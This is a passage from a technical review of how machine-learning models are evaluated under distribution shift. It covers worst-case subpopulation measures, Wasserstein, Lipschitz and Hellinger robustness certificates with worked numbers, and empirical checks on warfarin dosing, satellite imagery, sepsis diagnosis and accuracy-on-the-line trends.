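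The core attributes Z should include whatever is likely to differ between the held-out data and the setting where the model will be used. Li and colleagues mention demographic variables and task features such as prompt length. They recommend considering attributes jointly. In a dataset on the blood thinner warfarin, a dosing model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone.

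One way to choose α is to find the smallest group that the model must serve well. An evaluator who wants good doses for patients aged 50 or older of every race can set α to the share of the smallest of these racial groups, which is 5% in the warfarin data. The sample must be large enough to measure the model's performance on a group of that size.

Records from other sites can help set the size of a shift in a decision. Suppose doctors test 10% of patients at one hospital and 30% at another. Going from the lower rate to the higher one triples the share of tested patients, so α must be at most 1/3 to include the change. On the log-odds scale, the same change is a δ of 1.35. If the evaluator instead starts from the hospital that tests 30%, an α of 0.7 already allows testing to stop altogether, because a subpopulation can leave out every tested patient. No finite δ allows that. For changes in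 a decision, δ is therefore usually easier to control.

Thams and colleagues recommend showing domain experts the worst shift along with its loss, and narrowing the set if the shift is unrealistic. In their test-ordering example this takes three rounds:

1. With δ₀ and δ₁ unrestricted, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick one, and accuracy falls from 75% to 16%.
2. With δ₁ between −1 and 1, doctors test nobody, and accuracy is 50%.
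3. With δ₁ = 0 and a fall of at most 20 percentage points in the overall testing rate, accuracy is 69%.

The model and the data are the same in every round, so the whole rise from 16% to 69% comes from the restrictions. An evaluator who sees the accuracy after each round may be tempted to keep narrowing the set of shifts until it is acceptable. It would be safer to have the experts judge each shift before they learn its effect on accuracy, and to publish the final restrictions with the result.

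Sometimes a little information about the new site can replace much of this guesswork. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest using directional s-values to find the variables that matter most, then collecting simple summaries of those variables at the new site. In their example, researchers have studied a job programme in New York and want to predict its effect in Boston. If the effect is sensitive to age, they can find out the average age of job seekers in Boston and reweight the New York data to match it, changing the original distribution as little as possible. This gives an estimate of the effect in Boston, though it can still be wrong if the two cities differ in ways that the average age doesn't capture.

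## Can a guarantee cover every shift up to a given size?

Unlike the calculations so far, a distance-based certificate doesn't require the evaluator to choose attributes or describe how the data might change. The evaluator chooses a measure of distance between distributions and a radius ρ, and the certificate gives an upper bound on the average loss for every distribution within ρ of P, the distribution behind the held-out data. Researchers call this uncertainty set a *ball* around P.

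Such guarantees now exist for models of any size. But they are weak unless the shift is small, and evaluators can rarely tell how far the deployment data will be from P.

### Wasserstein certificates and smoothness

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If an aging camera makes every photograph slightly darker, the distance is small even though every photograph has changed.

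Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give a certificate based on a version that averages squared distances. Write z for an example and ℓ(z) for the model's loss on it. For any γ ≥ 0,

$$\sup_{W(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(Z)],\qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2\big\}.$$

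Here φ_γ(z₀) is the highest value that the loss minus a penalty can reach when z₀ is altered, where the penalty is γ per unit of squared distance from z₀. Within the ball the average penalty is at most γρ, so adding γρ to the average of φ_γ gives an upper bound on the average loss.

Computing φ_γ is difficult for the same reason as computing Blanchet and colleagues' stability criterion. The evaluator has to find the most harmful alteration of each example, and if the search misses it, the certificate is too low. This search is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, so Sinha and colleagues use smooth activations and a large γ. If γ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss and leaves a single peak, which gradient steps can find. The required γ depends on how fast the gradient of the loss can change.

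A large γ also increases the term γρ. If a network needs γ = 1,000 and its loss is at most 1, the bound is vacuous once ρ reaches 0.001, which allows a typical movement of about 0.03. The images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have an average length of 9.21 as vectors, so the certificate would be vacuous for changes of about 0.3% or more. Sinha and colleagues tested their method on a small MNIST network, and even there their γ gave a single peak for only 98% of the training images.

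A simpler certificate uses a *Lipschitz constant* K, a limit on how much the loss can change per unit of movement in the example. If the data move by an average distance of ρ, the average loss rises by at most Kρ. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly uses a proven limit on a network's sensitivity to bound its loss under covariate shift.

These limits are very large for large networks. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, it gives an upper bound of 36 million, which a better method reduces to about 5.5 million. Under the smaller bound, moving an image by a millionth of a unit could still change the output by more than 5 units.

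Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder still. Their standard self-attention, which combines information from different parts of a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the architecture and trained transformers with 145 million weights to have a known bound on this constant. A model with a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of the words or word fragments in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. A model that matched the ordinary transformer's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Its true sensitivity is probably far lower, since the largest internal value on a batch of real text was only 160, but a certificate must rely on the proven bound.

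These methods also can't certify an error rate directly, because the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant. (Adding random noise to the inputs can provide Wasserstein guarantees without a constant computed from the weights.)

### A bound that needs only the losses

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid smoothness by measuring distance differently. The *Hellinger distance* between distributions with densities p and q is

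$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2\,dz}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It depends on how often each example occurs, not on how similar examples are, so it doesn't matter how sharply the loss changes between neighbouring inputs.

The evaluator needs the model's losses on the held-out sample, but not its weights, gradients or architecture. The loss can be any function that lies between 0 and some maximum M. This rules out cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which has no maximum.

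The proof treats distributions as vectors:

1. The function √p has length 1, because p integrates to 1. The inner product of √p and √q is 1 − H².
2. Let f = M − ℓ, which is high where the model does well. The average of f under P is the inner product of √p and f√p.
3. The *Gram matrix* of √q, √p and f√p lists all their inner products, and its determinant can't be negative. For a given H, the only inner product that the evaluator can't get from P is that of √q and f√p. The condition on the determinant is a quadratic inequality that confines it to an interval.
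4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of this inner product is at most the average of f under Q times its average under P. Its lower limit therefore gives a lower limit on the average of f under Q, and so an upper limit on the average loss.

With m and v for the mean and variance of the loss under P, the result is

$$\sup_{H(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\; m+2C_\rho\sqrt v+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M-m-\frac{v}{M-m}\right],\qquad C_\rho=\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}.$$

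At ρ = 0, the bound equals the average loss. It rises with the variance because a shift can raise the average loss more when some losses are much higher than others. It holds only for radii ρ that satisfy ρ² ≤ 1 − (1 + (M − m)²/v)^(−1/2).

In practice the evaluator estimates m and v from n held-out examples. Weber and colleagues use two standard inequalities that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

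$$m\le\hat m+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \sqrt v\le\sqrt{\hat v}+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

Substituting these limits for m and √v gives a finite-sample certificate. With 10,000 examples, a 10% observed error rate, ρ = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the bound is 22.4%. It would be 20.0% if the true error rate were known to be 10%. The variance of the 0-1 loss depends only on the error rate, so one Clopper-Pearson limit on that rate is enough. Using it lowers the bound to about 20.9%.

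The paper's combined finite-sample formula omits the margin for the mean, 1.6 points in this example. As ρ approaches 0, the formula reduces to the observed average loss, which can't be a 99% upper bound on the true average. Evaluators should therefore make the substitution themselves. A later version in *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing term.

### Worked numbers for the error rate

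For a classifier with error rate e, the bound becomes

$$e+2C_\rho\sqrt{e(1-e)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e),\qquad \rho^2\le1-\sqrt e .$$

With e = 10% and ρ = 0.1, the constant C_ρ is 0.140, and the three terms are 10%, 8.4% and 1.6%, for a total of 20.0%. Other values are:

| Test error | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | Bound reaches 100% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 53.7% | ρ = 0.95 |
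| 10% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 32.4% | 74.8% | ρ = 0.83 |
| 20% | 25.9% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 85.9% | ρ = 0.74 |

Suppose a dataset has two labels, split 50/50. Changing the split to 64/36 shifts the data by a Hellinger distance of about 0.1, and changing it to 77/23 instead shifts the data by about 0.2.

For the 0-1 loss, the formula gives the exact worst case over the ball, so no proof could lower the bound. If φ and θ are the angles with sin²φ = e and cos θ = 1 − ρ², the formula equals sin²(φ + θ), and some distribution in the ball has exactly this error rate. That distribution makes all the examples the model gets wrong more common by one factor, and all the others less common by another. At e = 10% and ρ = 0.1, the errors become twice as common.

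Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, object that the bound is valid only below a threshold distance, which limits it to small shifts. For error rates, this is not a limitation, because the threshold is the distance from P to the distribution made up entirely of the model's errors, and beyond it the worst-case error rate is 100%. The objection is stronger for other losses, where the bound can stop applying before the worst case reaches M.

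### The price of covering every shift

The Hellinger ball contains shifts that a subpopulation analysis leaves out. If the right answer changes for 1% of the questions, as it did for questions about Messi's club when he moved, the new distribution is at distance 0.1 from the original. Adding entirely new kinds of examples until they make up 2% of the data also gives a distance of about 0.1. A certificate with ρ = 0.1 covers either change, even if the evaluator did not foresee it.

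But the certificate allows for a much larger rise in error than these shifts can cause. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, the changed answers can raise the rate to at most 11%, and the new examples to at most 11.8%. If the label balance moves from 50/50 to 64/36 and nothing else changes, the rate can reach at most 12.8%, when all the errors are on examples with the label that becomes more common. The certificate gives 20% in all three cases because the ball that contains these shifts also contains one that doubles the model's errors.

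The gap is wider for subpopulations. A group that makes up a share α of the data lies at a squared Hellinger distance of 1 − √α from the whole. To cover every group of 20% or more, the radius ρ must be about 0.74, which gives a bound of 98% when the held-out error rate is 10%. But the error rate of such a group can't exceed e/α, which is at most 50% here. The bound is higher because the ball also contains other distributions, including some in which errors are nearly ten times as common as in the held-out data, rather than at most five times.

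Like CVaR over individual examples, the 0-1 bound depends only on the average error rate, so it can't show whether the errors are concentrated in one group.

An evaluator can also get a tighter Hellinger bound by assuming that only the sizes of the groups change. The theorem then applies to the conditional risk μ(Z) instead of the individual loss, and conditional risks usually vary much less. For the earlier five-group classifier, the general bound at ρ = 0.1 is 20.5%. Using the five conditional risks and setting M to the highest of them, 30%, lowers the bound to 13.5%.

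Guarantees restricted to certain kinds of shift can also fail. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) compares general certificates with directional ones, which also assume the direction of the shift. In one experiment with a radius of 0.2, the directional intervals were 7.6 to 17.2 times narrower. But the actual shift was larger than 0.2, and the directional intervals contained only 30% of the values they were meant to cover.

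### Experiments on large models

Weber and colleagues computed 99% certificates for several pretrained networks. For images, they used EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. For text, they used BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews and DeBERTa, a related model, on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another. These were the first non-vacuous certificates against general distribution shift for a problem as large as ImageNet. The method uses only the networks' losses, so their size made no difference to it.

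They also certified the AUC of image classifiers, which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC compares pairs of examples, so if the positive and negative examples each shift by 0.1, the pairs can shift by 0.14.

To see how conservative the bounds are, the researchers generated 100,000 random changes in the label proportions of CIFAR-10 and Yelp. Some removed classes, and others added classes the model had never seen. All the measured losses lay within the certified limits, as a theorem guarantees, but there was a clear gap. The gap arises partly because random shifts seldom come near the worst case, and partly because the ball contains much more than label shifts.

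The certificate came much closer to the measured error on Colored MNIST. In the original data, digits from 0 to 4 are green and digits from 5 to 9 are red, and the classifier learns to rely on colour. The researchers then mixed in images with the colours swapped. If a share γ of the mixture has the original colours, the mixture's distance from the original data is √(1 − √γ). For a classifier that is always right on the original images and always wrong on the swapped ones, the certified and true error rates both equal 1 − γ. The fit is therefore close because the shift adds only images that the classifier gets wrong, and few real shifts are that harmful.

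To compare the Hellinger bound with Wasserstein certificates, the researchers needed a problem small enough for both, so they used two-dimensional normal data, networks with a few hidden units, and shifts that moved every point by the same vector. Sinha and colleagues' certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and a Lipschitz certificate loosened as the networks became wider or deeper. The Hellinger bound was tighter and barely depended on the network's size.

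However, the Hellinger bound benefits from this problem having only two dimensions. Moving the data by a distance s gives a Hellinger distance of √(1 − exp(−s²/8)), so small movements in many coordinates add up. Suppose an image has 3,072 independent, normally distributed values, each with a standard deviation of 1. Moving every value by only 0.1 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.99, which makes the certificate vacuous. A new camera that slightly changes every photograph could have the same effect. Wasserstein distances suit such shifts better, but their certificates for large networks run into the smoothness problem.

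Kang and colleagues applied the Hellinger bound to Llama-2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, combined with a system that retrieves relevant examples before the model answers. Their loss was one minus ROUGE-L, a score for how closely an answer matches a reference text. Across four text-generation datasets, the certified loss rose roughly linearly with ρ and stayed non-trivial up to ρ = 0.2. They created the shifted test sets by reweighting existing examples, so they could calculate ρ from the weights, but an evaluator facing a new group of users has no such weights.

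### How large will the shift be?

The Hellinger distance is hard to estimate, even with unlabelled data from the new site. Weber and colleagues call this largely an open problem. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) proves error bounds for estimates made with neural networks, but in some settings the bounds worsen as the number of dimensions grows.

A certificate needs an upper limit on the distance, which is harder to get than an estimate. For example, a site that produced only a random half of the images P could produce would have a Hellinger distance of about 0.54 from P. But there are so many possible images that a realistic sample from either source would contain no repeats, and nobody could tell the two apart. Ruling out such a case requires assumptions about how smoothly the distributions vary.

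Unlabelled data also can't show whether the relation between inputs and answers has changed. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) therefore estimates the change in the inputs from the new data and uses a ball only for the change in answers given inputs. This makes the ball smaller, but the evaluator still has to choose its radius.

The distance is easiest to calculate for a pure label shift, where it depends only on the label proportions. But an evaluator who knows the new proportions doesn't need a certificate, because they can calculate the new error rate directly by reweighting the error rate of each class.

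Another approach infers the radius from variation within the existing data. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) study models that output a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one, say, 95% of the time. They look for large slices of the validation data where the sets contain the right answer less often than that, enlarge the sets until they meet the target there, and calculate the corresponding radius. The reasoning is that future data might differ from today's average as much as today's subgroups do. Cauchois and colleagues call the method well motivated but heuristic, and a new kind of shift could be larger than the estimated radius.

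Since 2022 the most relevant evidence has come from psychology. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses. At each pair of sites they compared two quantities:

- The visible shift is the typical difference between the sites in participants' recorded attributes, such as age and education, measured in standard deviations.
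- The hidden shift is the change in the outcome that those attributes don't explain, also in standard deviations.

The hidden shift was usually no larger than the visible one. Prediction intervals that allowed for a hidden shift up to the size of the visible one were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals. Intervals that assumed no hidden shift missed the true result too often.

If the same pattern held for model losses, an evaluator could use the visible shift, which can be measured without new labels, to estimate how much hidden changes affect the error rate. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, the 0-1 loss has a standard deviation of 30 points. A visible shift of 0.2 would then suggest that hidden changes move the error rate by at most about 6 points (0.2 × 30). But Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings like theirs, where every site tries to follow the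 same procedure. They expect the pattern to fail if, for example, one site recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. It also had exceptions in their own data, so an evaluator could use it to estimate a limit on the effect of hidden changes but not to certify one.

Other recent work makes the radius easier to interpret or reduces the radius needed. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures the radius of the shift in metres for a system that predicts where road users will go. The researchers calibrated the system on road users going straight and tested it on turning ones. Allowing for the shift restored the intended 90% coverage, but increased the radius of the predicted region from 20 metres to between 30 and 37. An engineer can judge a shift in metres more easily than a Hellinger distance, though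 such a large predicted region is of little use to a car at a junction.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that a valid certificate may need a smaller radius than a ball that must contain the true distribution, because a loss bound can hold even if the distribution lies outside the ball. However, the result concerns sampling error, the distance between a sample and the population it came from, and not future change.

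None of this work gives a general way to bound the distance to an unseen deployment. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that in its image experiments a rival method's radius had no obvious value and had to be tuned empirically. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* takes the radius as given, either chosen by the designer or supplied as a valid upper confidence bound.

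An evaluator can instead ask how large a shift the model can tolerate, as with the stability measures based on KL divergence. A model with a 10% error rate and a limit of 20% can tolerate a shift of up to 0.1 in Hellinger distance. But for the 0-1 loss, ranking models by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary test accuracy.

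## Do worst-case evaluations predict performance after deployment?

An evaluator computes a worst-case figure before seeing any deployment data, so its practical value depends on whether models that score well on it also perform well after deployment. Li and colleagues applied W_α to drug-dosing models and satellite-image classifiers, and Subbaswamy and colleagues applied their conditional version to a model that diagnoses sepsis. Only the satellite and sepsis studies have outside data to check the results against. Both checks support worst-case evaluation, but they cover few models and few shifts, and researchers have tested simpler predictors far more widely.

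### Dosing models for warfarin

The best dose of the blood thinner warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Doctors usually find it by trial and error, and a wrong dose can have serious side effects. Li and colleagues used the records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had already found the right dose to compare four models that predict it from demographics, genetic markers and medical history. The models were linear regression, ridge regression (which penalizes large coefficients), random forests and XGBoost (both of which combine many decision trees). Earlier research had found that linear regression predicted the dose better on average than several more complicated methods, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it also performed well on the worst subpopulations.

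The evaluation used all the model's inputs as the core attributes Z, a cautious choice, and measured the loss as the squared error in the square root of the dose. Linear regression closely matched the other models at every subpopulation size, even at α = 5%. A hospital could therefore choose it for its simplicity without losing robustness of this kind.

However, all four models did badly on small subpopulations. At α = 5% the loss was as much as six times the average, so the typical error was about 2.4 times as large (the square root of six). This is surprisingly high. If the prediction errors were normally distributed with the same spread for every patient, W_α would equal the average loss for every α, and even the worst 5% of individual losses would average only 5.6 times the overall average. So either the models predict much worse for some identifiable kinds of patient, or the regression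 that estimates the conditional risk overfitted to chance errors. Overfitting is a real danger with so many attributes and fewer than 5,000 patients, especially for the uncorrected plug-in estimate.

The study shows how to compare models by their worst-case loss. It has no data from later years or other hospitals, so it can't show whether that comparison predicts performance after deployment.

### Satellite images from later years

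The satellite study includes later data from FMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. The networks were trained on 76,863 images taken between 2002 and 2013. Li and colleagues estimated W_α on 11,483 validation images from the same period, then measured performance on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

Three of the four networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Two of these were DenseNet-121s, one with ordinary training (ERM) and one with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes features whose best classifier differs between domains. The third used a different architecture, DPN-68. The fourth network was based on CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million captioned images and can classify an image by picking the class description that fits best.

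Li and colleagues adapted CLIP to satellite images with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original network and a copy fine-tuned on the new task. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it raises accuracy under distribution shift by 4 to 6 points over earlier work while keeping or improving the fine-tuned network's accuracy on ImageNet. Li and colleagues weighted the original network at 60% and the fine-tuned copy at 40%, because this mixture had about the same validation accuracy as the DenseNets.

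They defined subpopulations by location, region, year and cloud cover, and in a second version by the true label as well. The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. By average loss on the validation images, DenseNet IRM was the best of the four. By W_α, CLIP WiSE-FT was clearly better than the other three, and its lead grew as α shrank. The later images agreed with W_α:

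| Network | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 56% | 38% | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 53% | 33% | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 51% | 31% | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

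With 22,108 images, the standard error of each overall accuracy is about 0.3 points, so CLIP WiSE-FT's lead of 3 to 5 points isn't due to chance in the test images. Its advantage in W_α also remained when Li and colleagues used region, year and label as Z, and when they replaced the labels with CLIP's numerical encoding of their meaning.

### How much of the result is overconfidence?

The gap between the networks is much larger in loss than in accuracy. In Africa, DenseNet ERM's error rate was 67%, compared with 62% for CLIP WiSE-FT, but its loss was 76% higher. A model that gave all 62 classes the same probability would have a cross-entropy loss of ln 62, or 4.13. All three ImageNet-based networks had a higher loss than that in Africa, although they were right about 20 times as often as random guessing. Their loss was this high because they gave the right class a tiny probability when they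 were wrong.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that DenseNet ERM's overconfidence explains at least part of its poor results on subpopulations. They leave a full study of the 0-1 loss, which ignores confidence, to future work.

The comparison of average losses is also partly artificial. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average validation loss of 1.6, by far the lowest of the four models. To make the test harder, Li and colleagues adjusted its *temperature* until its average loss matched the highest among the other three. Temperature is a number that makes the predicted probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class ranks first. Without this adjustment, choosing the model with the lowest average loss would also have led to CLIP WiSE-FT.

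The adjustment may have helped the network in the worst-case comparison. Its losses in all three columns are close to what they would be if it had a loss of 2.3 on every correct answer and 3.5 on every wrong one. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of only 10% for the right class, which is very low for a network that is right 61% of the time. So Li and colleagues seem to have raised the average loss by making the predictions less confident. A network that spreads its probability widely rarely has a very large loss, which keeps W_α down. If they had reached the same average by making the predictions more confident, the worst-case loss would probably have been much higher at the same accuracy. A fairer test would set each network's temperature to minimize its validation loss before comparing worst cases.

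Li and colleagues also compared two other CLIP mixtures with two ImageNet-based networks of similar validation accuracy. The number in each mixture's name is the percentage weight of the fine-tuned copy:

| Network | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | W_0.1 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-24 | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% | 3.36 |
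| CLIP WiSE-27 | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% | 3.68 |

W_0.1 ranks these four networks correctly by later loss, which average loss doesn't. It ranks them less well by later accuracy. VGG-11 has a worse W_0.1 than ResNet-18, but its later accuracy is 5 points higher. CLIP WiSE-27 has a slightly worse W_0.1 than CLIP WiSE-24 but a higher later accuracy. Earlier accuracy ranks both pairs correctly, but it can't be used to predict that the CLIP mixtures would lose only 2 or 3 points while the other two networks lost 6 to 8.

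The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that W_α predicts later cross-entropy loss, and weaker evidence that it predicts accuracy. It covers eight networks, three of which mix the same two sets of weights, so its main result is effectively a single comparison between CLIP and ImageNet pretraining.

### Sepsis diagnosis at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested how a single change in medical practice affects models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The models use 17 features, including vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. The data came from 278,947 emergency department visits at one hospital over four years, and 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. The researchers evaluated the models on a held-out sample of 10,000 patients.

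Doctors at this hospital ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients, while doctors at a second hospital in the same network, with a similar patient population, ordered it for 23%. Subbaswamy and colleagues let the test orders change while keeping the distribution of demographics and disease fixed. They then lowered α until the test rate in the worst subpopulation reached 23%, at α = 0.39. They used the estimated accuracy on that subpopulation to predict how badly an ordinary random forest could do at the second hospital.

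The observed accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to the worst-case estimate and well inside its 95% confidence interval. The theory doesn't guarantee such a close match, because the worst case only limits how far accuracy can fall, and most real shifts should lower it less. Either the second hospital's doctors happened to order tests in nearly the way that lowers accuracy most, or some other difference between the hospitals lowered it too.

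The match is limited evidence that the evaluation predicts performance, because doubling the test rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and a forecast of no change would also have been close. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a rare disease. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate, and the subpopulation at α = 0.39 contains only about 80 patients with sepsis, so missing many of them would barely lower accuracy.

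The evaluation was more informative about where the model would fail. In smaller subpopulations, on which the model did worse, the correlation between having sepsis and getting the test was weaker. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. They also compared the model with a second random forest, designed to be stable when test ordering changes. The stable version did better on its own worst subpopulations, and the difference was statistically significant for α of 0.1 or less.

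Finally, they compared the ordinary model with qSOFA, a simple warning score that doctors already use, on the subpopulations where the model did worst. The model was significantly more accurate at every subpopulation size. This kind of result is useful to a regulator, who may care less about the exact loss than about whether a new model is ever worse than current practice.

### Why a worst case differs from a forecast

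A worst case assumes that the population moves towards the groups on which the model does badly. Real shifts can go either way. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* analyses this for a fixed model whose loss R_k on each group k stays the same while the group's share changes from π_k to π′_k. The average loss then changes by

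$$\sum_k(\pi'_k-\pi_k)\,R_k .$$

For the earlier five-group classifier, the overall error rate rises by 2.8 points if a tenth of the population moves from the best group (a 2% error rate) to the worst (30%), and falls by 2.8 points if the same share moves the other way. W_α reflects only the harmful shift, although both are the same size.

The satellite study could therefore test only how W_α ranks networks. CLIP WiSE-24 had a W_0.1 of 3.47 and a later loss of 2.85, while VGG-11 had a W_0.1 of 6.07 and a later loss of 3.68. As a forecast of later loss, W_0.1 would have been too high by 0.6 for CLIP WiSE-24 and by 2.4 for VGG-11.

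Deployment can also bring groups that are missing from the held-out data, and W_α doesn't measure performance on them. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) created such shifts within ImageNet by grouping similar classes. A network might learn the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, although people doing a simpler version of the task were only slightly less accurate than before. The satellite study may have included some of this kind of shift too, since many images of housing appeared in the later African data.

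When evaluators use a subgroup score to choose among many models, the top model may owe its place partly to luck, particularly if the smallest group has few examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found this problem when it compared ways of correcting models that rely on shortcuts. It chose settings by average accuracy over the groups in the validation data, and the chosen models did much worse on the test data than their validation scores suggested. On a version of CelebA, the setting with the best validation score wasn't the best on the test data. The paper warns that an extensive search can select a model because it gets two minority examples right by chance. An evaluator who picks a model by its estimated W_α should therefore estimate W_α again on fresh data.

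### Ordinary test accuracy as a predictor

The simplest alternative is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary held-out data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this on more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For many shifts, a model's accuracy A on the original test data almost determined its accuracy A′ on the shifted data:

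$$\Phi^{-1}(A')\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A)+b .$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, and a and b are the same for every model under a given shift. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, for example, a model with 95% accuracy drops to 87.5% and one with 80% drops to 72%, but the order of the models doesn't change.

On FMoW-WILDS, with the same 2016–2018 images that Li and colleagues used, ordinary accuracy explained 98.4% of the variation in later accuracy on the worst region across 162 models, measured on the probit scale. For ImageNet and a newer test set built by the same procedure, the figure was 99.6% across 219 models.

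Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose the inputs in two classes follow normal distributions in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ and no constant term then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)). Let the shift change μ to aμ + sΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1 and s is the size of the movement. The accuracy becomes

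$$A'=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\,\theta\cdot\mu+s\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right).$$

When the dimension d is high, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ fixed in advance, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes and leaves a straight line with slope a. The remaining deviation from this line is of order 1/√d.

The argument fails if someone picks Δ after seeing the classifier, because Δ can then point directly against θ. A worst-case evaluation assumes a shift chosen this way, so W_α measures how much a model's particular weaknesses could matter. Ordinary accuracy can still rank models well under shifts unrelated to those weaknesses.

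The linear trend also has exceptions among real shifts. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals. Networks that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Miller and colleagues think that much of this shift comes from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel value, ordinary accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the original images.

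Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower accuracy under distribution shift when the training data is noisy and many input features are irrelevant. They proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under shift and demonstrated the effect on real datasets.

Pretraining can move a model off the line too. In Miller and colleagues' tests, networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife camera photographs. CLIP WiSE-FT also departed from the pattern in Li and colleagues' study: it had the same ordinary accuracy as DenseNet ERM and DPN-68 but did better later. Li and colleagues chose networks with similar accuracy, so their study shows that W_α can add information when ordinary accuracy can't separate the candidates, but not that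 W_α is the better predictor across a wide range of models.

A strong overall trend is also of little use for ranking models with similar accuracy. If ordinary accuracy explains 98.4% of the variation in later accuracy, the typical prediction error is still about 13% of the standard deviation among models. When that standard deviation is 10 points, the error is about 1.3 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two good models.

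In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found a much less stable ranking among recent large pretrained models. They compared 16 pretrained image networks on nine satellite and aerial datasets, training only a small classifier or decoder on top of each network's fixed weights. They then simulated clouds and other degradation of increasing severity. By the third level of severity, the ranking on clean images predicted little of the ranking on degraded ones. The changes to the images were artificial, so this result doesn't contradict the trend that Miller and colleagues found across years and regions. But it does show that a model that ranks high on a standard benchmark may rank lower in bad weather.

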